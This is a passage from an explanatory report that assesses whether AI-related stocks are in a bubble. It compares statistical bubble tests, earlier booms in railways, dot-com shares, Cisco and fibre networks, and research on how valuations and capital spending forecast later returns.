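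The timing of Nvidia's episode favours an explanation based on profits. Sarkar and Wells report that it began after surprisingly good results in November 2023, intensified after the next results in February, and ended when analysts stopped raising their forecasts so quickly. They call this match with earnings news the sharpest validation of their method. But a fairly priced share would also rise when profits beat expectations. The match shows that the test detects something real, but it weakens the case for calling it a bubble.

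### When profits explode too

If a company's profits grow explosively, its share price should as well, so Phillips, Wu and Yu ran the same test on dividends. They argued that if prices are explosive and dividends aren't, the price must contain a bubble, provided that the discount rate is constant. They also showed that a changing discount rate can make a price explosive without a bubble. *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (2022) also calls it crucial to check dividends.

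A simpler remedy is to test the ratio of share price to earnings or dividends. If Nvidia's profits and share price both rise tenfold, the ratio doesn't change and the test detects no explosive growth. This accounts for profits that have already arrived, but it fails in two situations that matter for AI stocks.

In the first, investors correctly expect profits that are still years away. The earlier $100 share pays $5 next year, and its payments grow by 5% a year. If the company will also make a single extra payment of $100 in ten years, that payment adds $38.55 to the price today at a 10% required return, $42.41 next year and $90.91 in the ninth year. The extra value grows by 10% a year, as a bubble must. By the ninth year, the price has risen from 27.7 to 31.7 times the next regular dividend, so the ratio also looks as though it contains a bubble. When the company pays out the $100, the share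 price drops by about a third. The chart shows a bubble and a crash, even though investors paid a fair price throughout.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) model the general version of this problem in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*. In their model, a new technology temporarily raises dividend growth, investors expect this, and there is no bubble. They ran the newer test on prices simulated from the model, using a threshold meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time. The test gave a false alarm in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in 100% when applied to prices relative to dividends.

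Those rates depend on the assumption that investors foresee the technology's whole course. In another simulation, investors learn about the technology as they go, and the false-alarm rate for the price-dividend ratio is 29%, still about six times the intended rate. The problem extends beyond academic papers, since the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely uses the same kind of test on house prices.

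The second situation is a bubble in earnings. The S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio has fallen since October 2025, so a test on that ratio would show no explosive rise. That result would not reassure someone who expects earnings to collapse.

Chen and colleagues propose another remedy. They estimate how the Nasdaq moved with technology investment, productivity and patents in 2006–2019, use that relationship to predict the index from 2020 to 2025, and test the difference between the actual and predicted index. The index was on average about 17% below the prediction. The test statistic was −0.275, well below the 1.810 needed for even weak evidence of explosive behaviour, and varying the years used to estimate the relationship did not change the result.

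However, their prediction counts technology spending as evidence of value. In the 2006–2019 data, a 10% rise in investment goes with a 23% rise in the predicted index, compared with 4% in the 1975–1990 data they used to study the dot-com boom. If hyperscalers are building too many data centres, the wasted money raises the estimate of what the index should be worth, and does so about five times as strongly under the newer relationship.

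Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that a boom in share prices can itself raise investment, so finding no bubble after the adjustment doesn't rule one out. A positive result should be more reliable, because the adjustment makes a bubble harder to find.

The method does detect a bubble in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000, but only just. The statistic is 1.952, against a 10% threshold of 1.918. It falls below the threshold when the relationship is estimated on data ending in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, or when the investment figures are from a few months earlier. Because the method barely detects the dot-com bubble, its failure to detect one in AI stocks is weak evidence that there isn't one.

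### Other studies of the largest technology stocks

Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom*, applied the newer test to the Magnificent Seven and the Nasdaq, using data from January 2017 to January 2025. They allowed for market and industry movements when testing individual stocks. They found bubbles in all seven stocks at some point, and in all but Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. However, their estimates of δ for the later period were close to one, so the growth was only slightly explosive.

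Chen and colleagues tested the same seven companies before and after adjusting for each company's revenue and research spending. Their results are in the table beside the others. Their data cover a longer period, and the strong signal for Tesla comes largely from 2020–2021.

| Company | Basele and colleagues, Dec 2022–Jan 2025 | Chen and colleagues, unadjusted | Chen and colleagues, adjusted | Sarkar and Wells, 2022–2026 |
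|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apple | No | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tesla | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No company has the same result in all four columns. Apple's share price appears explosive only after Chen and colleagues adjust for its revenue and research. Revenue and research explain less of the share price for Apple than for most of the other companies, so the signal may reflect a poor prediction more than an unusual price.

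The results for Nvidia are easier to interpret. In three of the four columns, its price accelerated in a way that a random walk seldom does. The signal disappears once Chen and colleagues allow for growth in revenue and research spending, which suggests that the business grew fast enough to explain the rise in its share price but doesn't show that the growth will last.

The studies also disagree about the Nasdaq as a whole. Basele and colleagues find a bubble between December 2022 and January 2025. Chen and colleagues use the same test and find none after 2000, even before any adjustment. Their monthly data go back to 1975, and their shortest window is about four years, which is long enough to dilute a two-year rise.

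Estimated dates for the dot-com bubble also vary. Using the newer test without adjustment, Chen and colleagues find a brief episode in May 1996 and a second from November 1999 to March 2000, while Phillips, Wu and Yu find a single episode lasting more than six years. Because estimates of when the dot-com bubble began differ by several years, estimated dates for AI stocks need at least as much caution.

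### Log-periodic models

Didier Sornette, a physicist who also studies finance, and his colleagues developed the log-periodic power law model, which also uses prices alone to find bubbles. Wang and Chen describe the pattern it detects as growth that is faster than exponential, with oscillations that speed up. Suppose a price doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three. If that continued, the price would be infinite after 24 months, so the pattern has to break before then. The model estimates this end date and treats it as the most likely time for a crash or a change of trend. In the theory behind the model, the acceleration comes from investors copying one another.

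The model therefore makes a prediction that right-tailed tests don't, and its record is mixed. In July 2009, Sornette and colleagues forecast that the boom in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that the S&P 500 would fall severely from around the start of 2003 until the first half of 2004, but the index rose by 26% in 2003.

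Fitting the model means estimating seven numbers at once, including the final date, and a few more weeks of prices can move that date substantially. Wang and Chen warn that the model needs careful calibration. With so many numbers to adjust, it can closely fit many accelerating charts, so a good fit to an AI stock would be weak evidence that a crash was near. The model also doesn't use profit data, so, like the other tests, it has difficulty telling a bubble from a business that is growing unusually fast.

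## What earlier technology booms looked like at the time

Earlier booms offer a different kind of evidence from price tests because their outcomes are known. They are useful for checking what a careful investor could have worked out from the figures available before prices fell.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Parliament, which had to approve every new line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), estimates that Britain spent £44 million on building railways in 1847. This was 7.3% of GDP and more than twice what the country spent on its armed forces. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, by Campbell and Turner (2015), cites an estimate of 6.7%. Nearly all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin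 and the Brontë sisters.

Share valuations gave little warning. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, compared established railways with the 22 largest non-railway companies each week from 1843 to 1850. Railway shares rose 72% between January 1843 and August 1845. Judged by dividend yields alone, they looked significantly more expensive than the other shares in 80 of the 417 weeks. But railway dividends were growing fast, and when Campbell accounted for companies' actual dividend growth over the next two years, railways did not look overpriced in any week. When he accounted for six years of growth, they looked overpriced in 41 weeks. Investors seem to have forecast growth well for the next two years but not beyond that.

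A forward price-to-earnings ratio has a similar weakness. Railway dividends kept rising until July 1847, nearly two years after share prices peaked, so dividend yields rose while shareholders lost money. Campbell and Turner find that dividends rose from 4.7% of the shares' face value in 1843 to 7.0% in 1847, then fell to 2.7% by the end of 1850. They had not returned to their 1847 level by 1870, when the data end.

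The railways' spending plans were much more revealing. Enthusiasts expected a network of at least 20,000 miles at a promised cost of £20,000 a mile, for a total of £400 million. Many investors hoped for dividends of 10%. If running the trains took a third of revenue, the companies would need revenue of £60 million a year to pay those dividends. Odlyzko also finds that investors were implicitly expecting £60 million a year by 1850 to 1852. That would have been more than a tenth of GDP and about as much as the government collected in taxes. The industry's actual revenue was £6 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852.

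Almost nobody published this calculation, although anybody could have done it. Critics of the boom, including *The Times*, argued that railway building would drain money from the rest of the economy. The debate was about whether Britain could afford to build the lines and hardly addressed who would pay to use them.

In 1845 an optimist could still have argued that Parliament would reject most of the schemes. By August 1846 it had approved enough of them to commit the industry to at least £217 million of capital. On the same assumptions, the railways would have needed revenue of about £33 million a year, more than five times their 1845 revenue. Shares had already fallen about 18% from their peak and then steadied. They lost nearly half of their remaining value between January 1847 and the end of 1850. An investor who made the payback calculation in August 1846 would have missed the peak but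 could still have avoided most of the loss by selling.

Campbell doubts that investors could have foreseen so much. The potato blight appeared in September 1845, harvests failed, and a financial crisis followed in 1847. These shocks help explain why the fall was so steep, but not why dividends stayed low for two decades after the economy had recovered. The low dividends fit Odlyzko's view that the network was too large for the traffic.

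The companies forecast returns of about 7% a year to Parliament, less than investors hoped for. For every £100 of planned construction cost, companies with lines approved in 1845 expected £11.40 of annual revenue and £7 after running costs, which they put at 39% of revenue. According to Odlyzko, construction then cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took half of revenue, and revenue was 30% to 40% lower than forecast. Using the middle of that range, a line planned at £100 cost £150, brought in £7.40 a year and kept £3.70. That is a return of 2.5%, close to the 2.7% dividend that shareholders received. Any one of these errors alone would have left a return of about 4.5% or more.

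The York and North Midland Railway's average profits hid how badly its newest lines were doing. A shareholders' committee investigating the accounts found that lines Parliament had approved before 1845 earned a return of 7.65%, while those approved in 1845 earned 4.15% and those approved in 1846 earned 0.07%. Charlotte Brontë's shares in the company, issued at £50 and once trading at £120, had fallen to £20 by late 1849. Microsoft's and Alphabet's overall profits could similarly hide the return on their newest data centres.

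Expanding was probably the right choice for each railway company, but shareholders as a group still lost. Campbell and Turner compare the managers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. If one company didn't build a branch line, a rival would build it and take its passengers. The share of established companies' routes with no competing line fell from 72% in 1843 to 32% in 1850. Companies with larger networks earned better returns in 1850, though the sample was only 17 companies. In a separate study, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner find that very few investors were naive and that railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors. The presence of sophisticated buyers in today's market is therefore weak reassurance.

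Promoters also liked to cite passenger numbers, which on established lines had run at more than twice the forecasts. But many of those passengers travelled only a few stops, so revenue had merely matched the forecasts. The number of tokens that AI models process could easily mislead people in the same way.

### Internet shares and Cisco

Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, studied companies that Morgan Stanley classed as internet businesses. Their shares returned more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost the entire gain by the end of 2000. At their peak, they made up 6% of the US stock market's value and a fifth of its trading.

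Price-to-earnings ratios were useless for most dot-com companies because they had no earnings. About three-quarters of the companies that listed in the United States in 1999 were losing money. Ofek and Richardson instead estimated each company's earnings by multiplying its revenue by the profit margin of a similar traditional business. A company worth $5 billion with $100 million of revenue and an assumed 10% margin has an implied price-to-earnings ratio of 500. By the same method, OpenAI, valued at 17 times revenue, has a ratio of 170 with a 10% margin, or 57 with a 30% margin.

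Investors who thought internet share prices were absurd may have failed to push them down because they couldn't borrow enough shares to sell short. Short sellers borrow a share, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. If nobody will lend them the share, they can't make that bet, and optimists set the price. In February 2000, short sellers had borrowed an average of 2.8% of internet companies' shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies, and borrowing fees suggested that shares to borrow were scarce.

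Option prices were a second sign. An investor can copy a share by buying a call option (a right to buy at a fixed price), selling a put option (a right to sell at that price) and investing the present value of the fixed price in a safe bond. If the share costs $100 and the copy costs $95, anyone who can short the share will do so, buy the copy and keep $5. Ofek and Richardson found that, after trading costs, shares cost more than their copies in 36% of the cases they checked among internet companies and 24% among other companies.

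This is unusually direct evidence of overpricing because it compares two prices for the same payoff and requires no forecast of profits. It is also limited, because the data cover three days and show how often a share cost more than its copy, not by how much. The 24% for ordinary companies suggests that some of the gaps are noise.

Founders and early investors usually agree not to sell for some months after a company lists. An unusually large number of these agreements, called lock-ups, expired in 2000, which allowed many more shares onto the market. Internet shares fell by as much as 33% relative to the market in the six months after their lock-ups ended. Limits on selling are a poor explanation for the prices of the largest AI stocks, since Nvidia's and Microsoft's shares are easy to borrow and sell short. They fit recent listings such as SpaceX and Anthropic better. If insiders at those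 companies accepted the usual terms, many more shares will become available within months.

Unlike the young internet companies, Cisco sold the equipment that carries internet traffic, and it was profitable and growing. Its shares rose by about 4,000% between the end of 1994 and March 2000, when it briefly became the world's most valuable company at more than $550 billion. Analysts expected its sales to grow by over 35% a year for the next two years, as Sherwood News recounts, and one predicted that it would be the first company worth $1 trillion.

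At one point that year the shares cost more than 200 times the past year's earnings. Suppose investors wanted a return of 10% a year and expected the shares to trade at 25 times earnings a decade later. The price would have to rise 2.6-fold while the multiple fell to an eighth of its level, so earnings would have to grow nearly 21-fold, or about 35% a year for ten years. Analysts were forecasting growth of that order for two years. Uncertainty about growth, which Pástor and Veronesi used to defend Nasdaq prices, might justify part of the gap between the forecasts and the growth required. But a 21-fold increase is much harder to imagine for the most valuable company in the world than for a small one.

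Cisco's market value was about $60 billion by October 2002 (Fortune, 2026), and its shares didn't pass their March 2000 peak of $80.06 until 10 December 2025. By then, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High*, revenue had nearly quintupled since 1999 and earnings per share had grown eightfold, or about 8% a year. US consumer prices had risen by roughly 90%, so the shares would have needed to reach about $150 to keep up with inflation, ignoring the dividends Cisco began paying in 2011. Their record of $119.36 in May 2026 was well below that. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, attribute the recovery largely to AI spending.

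### Fibre networks

Many of Cisco's customers were spending investors' money. Some were internet start-ups, and others were telecoms companies laying fibre-optic cable between American cities after a 1996 law opened the industry to more competition. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance networks cost around $100 billion. Total capital spending by US telecoms companies rose to a little over 1% of GDP in 2000.

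A false statistic helped justify the building of internet networks in the 1990s. Executives at WorldCom, which ran one of the largest, told audiences for years that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had grown at about that pace for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was doubling roughly once a year. Over five years, annual doubling produces 32-fold growth, while doubling every 100 days produces more than 300,000-fold growth. Researchers at AT&T published the slower estimate in 1998, but it made little difference to investors.

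Engineers were also learning to send dozens of signals down a single glass fiber, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By 2001, less than 5% of long-distance capacity was in use, by common estimates. Competitors that had already paid for their cables cut prices to win the available traffic.

Telecoms companies had paid for their cables mostly with debt, some of it from their suppliers. Lucent, the largest American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion of finance by 2000. When those customers failed, Lucent lost the money it had lent them and their future orders, and its shares fell more than 95% from their peak. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom went bankrupt that July with about $41 billion.

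Some telecom companies' accounts were misleading. In 2001 and early 2002, WorldCom recorded about $3.8 billion of operating costs as capital spending, which turned losses into reported profits. Some network companies also sold capacity to one another and booked the sales as revenue. Investors who relied on these companies' earnings or revenue multiples were using partly invented numbers. Debt and the price of capacity were better guides, since a company can't easily hide its debts or stop its rivals from charging less.

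The Next Web points out that fibre laid in 1999 still carries internet traffic, though the firms that laid it went bankrupt. Later owners bought the networks cheaply and earned a return on the lower price.

### Booms that paid off

Britain had an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, and it turned out well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls it wildly speculative and puts the investment, as a share of GDP, at the equivalent of about $2 trillion in the United States. Share prices collapsed in 1837, but companies kept building, and their lines cost 70% to 100% more than planned. Promoters in 1836 had forecast profits averaging 11.7%. By 1845 shareholders were receiving 5% to 6%, about half the forecast but more than the roughly 3% paid by government bonds. Investors who sold in 1837 would have regretted it within a few years.

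Those lines succeeded partly because their revenue forecasts were fairly accurate. Forecasters, known as traffic takers, counted the coaches, wagons and canal boats already serving a route and assumed that a railway would double the number of passengers. The method failed in the 1840s, when companies had already connected many of the busiest places. Campbell and Turner find that the districts that gained their first station between 1843 and 1850 had far fewer people than those already on the network. Investors had also learned from the success of the 1830s that sceptics were usually wrong, which made the second boom larger.

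A more recent example is Amazon's cloud business, which began renting out computing power in 2006. *BusinessWeek* put the plan on its cover as a risky bet, and investors complained for years about Amazon's spending on servers and warehouses. Amazon first published the cloud division's profits in 2015. In 2024 the division made an operating profit of about $40 billion, more than half of the company's total. But Amazon could add servers as paying customers arrived, so it never had to commit several years' spending ahead of demand, whereas hyperscalers are doing so now.

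Forecasters sometimes badly underestimate a technology. In the early 1980s, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T to expect 800,000 mobile-phone subscribers in the United States by 2000. Odlyzko notes that there were over 100 million.

Comparisons with past bubbles rarely include steep rises that levelled off or kept going. Ren and Reinicke describe a study by Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, of ten stock-market bubbles since 1900. On average, the bubbles lasted just over two and a half years, and prices rose 244% from trough to peak. The Nasdaq 100 had gained 130% in the three years to January 2026, a smaller rise over a longer period. Because the study covers only bubbles, it can't show how often a rise like this one ends in a crash, or whether AI shares still had a long way to climb or were overdue for a fall.

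Studying only the booms that crashed can greatly exaggerate the value of a warning sign. Suppose half of all technology booms end in a crash, close to the rate that Greenwood, Shleifer and You found for steep industry rises. Suppose also that heavy spending on new capacity appears in 90% of the booms that crash and 80% of those that don't. Someone who studies only the crashes will see heavy spending almost every time and take it for a strong warning. But 53% of all booms with heavy spending crash, barely more than the 50% for booms in general.

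The bias can also make high prices look justified. Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value after their 1999 peak, but by the end of 2024 they had risen about 40-fold from that peak. People who cite Amazon to defend expensive AI shares are choosing one of the few survivors from a large group of companies, most of which never recovered. The Next Web similarly notes that the argument that growth will eventually justify high prices was wrong about Cisco and right about Amazon.

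The internet and fibre crashes are closer to one case than to two, because internet companies and fibre networks had many of the same investors, bought from the same suppliers and collapsed at about the same time. The three crashes in this section therefore provide fewer than three separate pieces of evidence.

### AI beside the earlier booms

The table uses the peak of each earlier boom and the figures for AI from late 2026.

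| | Railways, 1845–47 | Internet shares and Cisco, 2000 | Fibre networks, 2000 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Profits** | Good on older lines, and rising until 1847 | None at most internet companies, solid at Cisco | Weak, and sometimes false | Very large at Nvidia and the hyperscalers, none at OpenAI |
| **Multiples** | Close to other shares, after allowing for two years' dividend growth | Above 200 times past earnings at Cisco, about 50 times expected earnings for the technology sector | Often no earnings to measure | About 18 times expected earnings at Nvidia |
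| **Peak yearly spending** | About 7% of GDP | Small | A little over 1% of GDP | About 2.4% of US GDP, for four hyperscalers' worldwide spending |
| **Debt** | Moderate, with most money from shareholders | Low | Very high | Low at hyperscalers but rising, high at some data-centre companies |
| **Use of capacity** | Busy, but with falling revenue per mile | Not applicable | Below 5% | About 80% for AI chips in January |
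| **Life of the assets** | Decades | Not applicable | Decades for cable, years for electronics | Three to six years for chips, decades for buildings |

Wang and Chen call the analogy with earlier booms "useful but dangerous", and the table shows why. Someone looking for a precedent for today's market can find one in every row.

Nvidia resembles Cisco in that it sells equipment to companies that depend partly on investors' money. When that money dried up, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold inventory and reported a loss of about $1 billion for the year to July 2001. But nearly all of the fall in its share price came from a lower price-to-earnings multiple rather than the slump in orders. At 25 times earnings instead of 200, Cisco's shares would have cost about $10 in March 2000, and at the bottom in 2002 they traded at almost $9. Nvidia's shares trade at 18 times expected earnings,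 so their multiple has much less room to fall.

Nvidia's profit margin has more room to fall than Cisco's had in 2000. Cisco kept about 14 cents of each dollar of sales as profit that year, while Nvidia keeps more than 50. In the extreme case that competition or a glut cut Nvidia's margin to Cisco's level, its profit would fall by almost three-quarters even if sales didn't change.

The hyperscalers look more like the established railways. They are profitable, they build partly to keep rivals out, and their reported earnings are still rising. Railway investors were counting on revenue rising tenfold within about six years, but it rose two and a half times. To repay the hyperscalers' spending from 2024 to 2026, AI revenue would have to roughly triple on Boston Consulting Group's assumptions and grow about elevenfold on Kupperman's. The growth needed is close to what railway investors expected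 only if Kupperman's assumptions are right.

The railway boom had many prominent critics, but investors ignored them. The AI boom has also drawn scepticism. Ren and Reinicke count more than 12,000 news stories that mentioned an "AI bubble" in November 2025, and quote a Barclays strategist who thinks such scrutiny prevents extreme moves. The railway critics mostly asked the wrong question, whereas today's sceptics publish detailed estimates of how much customers must pay. Companies also report their results every three months, so disappointing revenue should show up sooner than it did in the 1840s.

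The AI boom differs most from the fibre boom in how much capacity sits unused. Most of the fibre in 2001 carried no traffic, while computing capacity is scarce for now, so investors are less likely to suddenly find that much of it is going to waste.

If AI companies overbuild, their chips will stay useful for less time than railways or cables did. Suppose only 5% of a new network is in use and demand doubles every year. The network fills in a little over four years. By then, a cable that lasts 25 years has used up about a sixth of its life, and its owner can still recover much of the cost, while a chip that lasts six years has used up nearly three-quarters. A glut of chips would also clear sooner, because old chips would go out of use, and whoever then owned the buildings and power connections could fill them with new chips.

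## How well valuations, spending and price rises forecast returns

Researchers have tested how well high valuations, heavy investment and steep price rises forecast shareholders' later returns, using decades of data that include uneventful years as well as famous booms. All three have had some forecasting power, but less than one would expect from a chart drawn with hindsight.

### Valuations and the next ten years

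In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (1998), the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller compared CAPE, which divides share prices by ten years' average real earnings, with what shares returned over the following ten years. As *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* recounts, they used American data from 1871 onwards and estimated a line of this form:

real return over the next ten years = a + b × CAPE today + error

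The estimate of b was negative, so high CAPE readings tended to come before decades of poor returns. In later versions of the regression, CAPE accounts for roughly a third of the variation in ten-year returns.

There is good reason to expect a link between valuations and later returns. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, start from a company that pays out part of its earnings and reinvests the rest. Shareholders earn the dividend yield plus growth, and growth equals the reinvested fraction times the return on the reinvested money. If the reinvested money earns exactly what investors require, the expected return after inflation is the earnings yield, however much of its earnings the company pays out.

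The forecast return depends heavily on which earnings an analyst uses. At the S&P 500's current yield of 2.6% on CAPE earnings, $100 would grow to about $129 over ten years after inflation. At its 5.9% yield on expected earnings, $100 would grow to about $177. The first figure assumes profits will fall back to their ten-year average, and the second assumes they will stay at the level analysts expect for 2027.

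The regression also rests on much less data than it seems to. Shiller's figures cover about 155 years, or fifteen separate decades, and calculating the first CAPE uses up the first decade, which leaves fourteen. An analyst can plot more than 1,600 points by starting a new ten-year period every month, but the periods starting in January and February 1990 share 119 of their 120 months, so the second adds almost nothing. If there were no true link between CAPE and returns, fourteen separate decades would still produce a fit of 28% or better by chance about one time in twenty, and a fit of a third is only a little better than that.

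The regression also benefits from hindsight. Every CAPE after the highest one in a record is lower by definition, so part of the apparent tendency for high valuations to fall would appear even if valuations wandered at random.

We have the least data on what happens after valuations as high as today's. The only completed ten-year periods that began with CAPE as high as it is now started between 1998 and 2000. Shares lost money after inflation in those decades, but all of them include the same crash. When the regression produced a dire forecast at the end of the 1990s, Campbell and Shiller wrote that "we cannot trust a linear regression line" so far outside the usual range, according to Campbell and Thompson.

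### Forecasts made without hindsight

An investor in 1965 could not have used a line fitted to data up to 2005. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, therefore gave their forecaster only the data available at the time. For each year, they estimated the line on earlier years, forecast how far shares would beat Treasury bills, and moved on a year. They compared the errors with those of a forecaster who always predicted the average of past returns:

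out-of-sample R² = 1 − (average squared error of the forecast) / (average squared error of the past average)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a negative score means the investor would have done better to ignore the variable. The table gives the results for the inverse of CAPE.

| Forecast | Fit with hindsight | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead, from 1902 | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| One year ahead, from 1965 | 4.9% | −11.5% |
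| Five years ahead, from 1902 | 16.5% | −2.9% |
| Five years ahead, from 1965 | 16.5% | −25.7% |

CAPE forecast returns fairly well in the first half of the twentieth century and badly after 1965, when shares were often expensive by past standards and kept rising. Most other variables did no better. Welch and Goyal tried 90 combinations of prices, dividends and earnings averaged over different periods. They found 27 that worked with hindsight, and only five of those also beat the past average return out of sample. Several other predictors seemed to work only because of the oil shock of 1973–1975.

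A regression that used most of the variables at once explained 41% of the variation in five-year returns in the data used to fit it. Out of sample, its R² was about −500%, so its squared errors were roughly six times those from using the past average return as the forecast. An analyst who keeps adding indicators until they "explain" the dot-com crash also risks building a model that fits the past but forecasts badly.

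Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would have followed the regressions blindly. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were cheap relative to earnings, but the short record then available implied that cheap shares did badly, so the regression forecast losses. Campbell and Thompson added two rules. The investor ignores the estimated link if its sign is the opposite of what theory implies, and raises the forecast return over Treasury bills to zero if it is negative. With both rules, all four of their valuation ratios, including the inverse of CAPE, had an out-of-sample R² of at least 2% for returns a year ahead.

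An R² of 2% is small but useful. Between 1927 and 2005, shares beat Treasury bills by an average of 6 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. A forecaster with an R² of 2% would typically move the forecast up or down by 2.7 points, so the expected gain over bills might be 3.3% in a year when shares are expensive and 8.7% when they are cheap. This justifies holding somewhat fewer shares when they are expensive. But the typical error falls only from 19.2 points to 19.0, so the forecaster would know almost nothing about whether the next year would bring a crash.

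Welch and Goyal were not persuaded, because the inverse of CAPE still did worse than the past average when they applied the two rules to monthly forecasts. The zero floor applied in more than half of all months, and an investor who followed the forecasts would have been as much worse off as if they had paid a fee of 0.13% of wealth a month. The two pairs of researchers disagree partly because Campbell and Thompson let the forecaster learn from share prices before 1927, which Welch and Goyal exclude from their monthly tests for lack of reliable monthly dividend data.

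A second dispute is about how much a long run of failed forecasts proves. An earlier version of the reply, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, shows that a variable with a real and stable link to returns is quite likely to forecast badly for an extended period. Welch and Goyal answer that a real predictor should improve as data accumulate, whereas the ones they tested did well early and badly late. Their answer is a strong objection to relying on the estimated size of the effect. It is a weaker objection to the general idea that expensive shares return less, because a permanent rise in valuations could make the forecasts inaccurate for decades even if the link between price and return still held.

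Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables that other researchers had proposed since the first study. More than a third of the new variables no longer worked even with hindsight, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A small number still performed reasonably well. Goyal and Welch's 2004 working paper, the first version of their study, had concluded that the variables it tested could not support any belief about whether the market was too high, so such a belief had to rest on theory. For AI stocks, that means the judgment depends mainly on arguments about future profits and required returns.

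### Heavy investment and later returns

Companies that sharply increased their capital spending have, on average, had lower stock returns afterwards. In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (2004), Sheridan Titman, John Wei and Feixue Xie compared each American company's capital spending, as a share of sales, with its average over the previous three years. A company that spent 10%, 12% and 14% of its sales in three successive years and then 36% would be spending at three times its average. Between 1973 and 1996, companies with the largest increases returned about 2 percentage points a year less than those with the largest cuts, after adjusting for size, valuation and recent price changes.

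The hyperscalers would rank high on this measure. Their planned spending for 2026 is more than three times what they spent in 2024, and their sales have grown far more slowly. The effect was also strongest among companies with plenty of cash and little debt, like most of the hyperscalers. Titman, Wei and Xie suspected that managers with spare cash expand their companies too much and that investors are slow to notice. They found no such effect in the later 1980s, when hostile takeovers threatened managers who wasted money. Alphabet and Meta don't face that threat today because their founders control the votes.

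Even so, a shortfall of 2 percentage points a year implies modest overpricing. If investors require 10% a year and earn 8% for five years, they paid about 9% too much.

Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill found a much larger gap in *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2008). They ranked American companies by the past year's growth in total assets, including acquisitions and cash as well as buildings and equipment. From 1968 to 2003, stocks of the slowest-growing tenth returned about 13 percentage points a year more than those of the fastest-growing tenth when companies were weighted by size, and about 20 points more when they were weighted equally.

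*Dissecting Anomalies* (2008), by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, found the asset-growth effect among small companies but not big ones, although Cooper, Gulen and Schill had reported it for large companies too. *Replicating Anomalies* (2020), by Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang, retested 452 published patterns in share returns, giving the smallest companies less weight, and about two-thirds failed. Patterns based on investment held up better than most, but the patterns that survived were generally much weaker than first reported. CoreWeave, which has multiplied its assets in a few years by borrowing, is therefore a better match for this evidence than Microsoft.

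Economists also disagree about why low returns tend to follow heavy investment. Some think investors overrate growing companies. Others think companies invest more when investors require lower returns, so nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a project costs $100 and will pay $9 a year forever. If investors require a 10% return, the project is worth $90 and the company doesn't build it. If they require 8%, it is worth $112.50 and the company builds it. Shareholders then earn the lower return they required, so low returns follow the investment.

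Akiko Watanabe and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the two explanations by looking at other countries. They found the asset-growth effect strongest in developed markets where share prices reflect information well. This fits the explanation based on lower required returns, since mistakes should be more common in less efficient markets. That explanation is harder to apply to the AI boom, because hyperscalers raised their spending over the past year while the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose by 0.9 of a percentage point. For required returns to have fallen, investors must have accepted much less extra return for the risk of holding shares.

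Economy-wide investment spending has also forecast the market's return in at least one test. Welch and Goyal studied the ratio of business investment to the stock of capital, using data starting in 1947. Its out-of-sample score over five-year periods was 13%, far better than CAPE's. The table shows the ratio's forecasts, around the dot-com crash, of the percentage by which shares would beat Treasury bills over five years.

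| Period | Forecast from the past average | Forecast from investment | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | +35% | +25% | +79% |
| 1997–2001 | +36% | +9% | +31% |
| 1998–2002 | +36% | −1% | −21% |
| 1999–2003 | +39% | −9% | −17% |
| 2000–2004 | +40% | −7% | −22% |
| 2001–2005 | +40% | −6% | −8% |

From the end of 1997, the investment ratio predicted poor returns over the next five years, while the past average still predicted gains of more than a third. In the two years before that, the investment ratio's forecasts were far too low. The six periods overlap, and one crash caused the poor returns in the last four, so the table contains roughly one success. Welch and Goyal called the variable promising but hesitated to endorse it for this reason. Its one-year forecasts were slightly less accurate than the past average.

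### Industries that have doubled in two years

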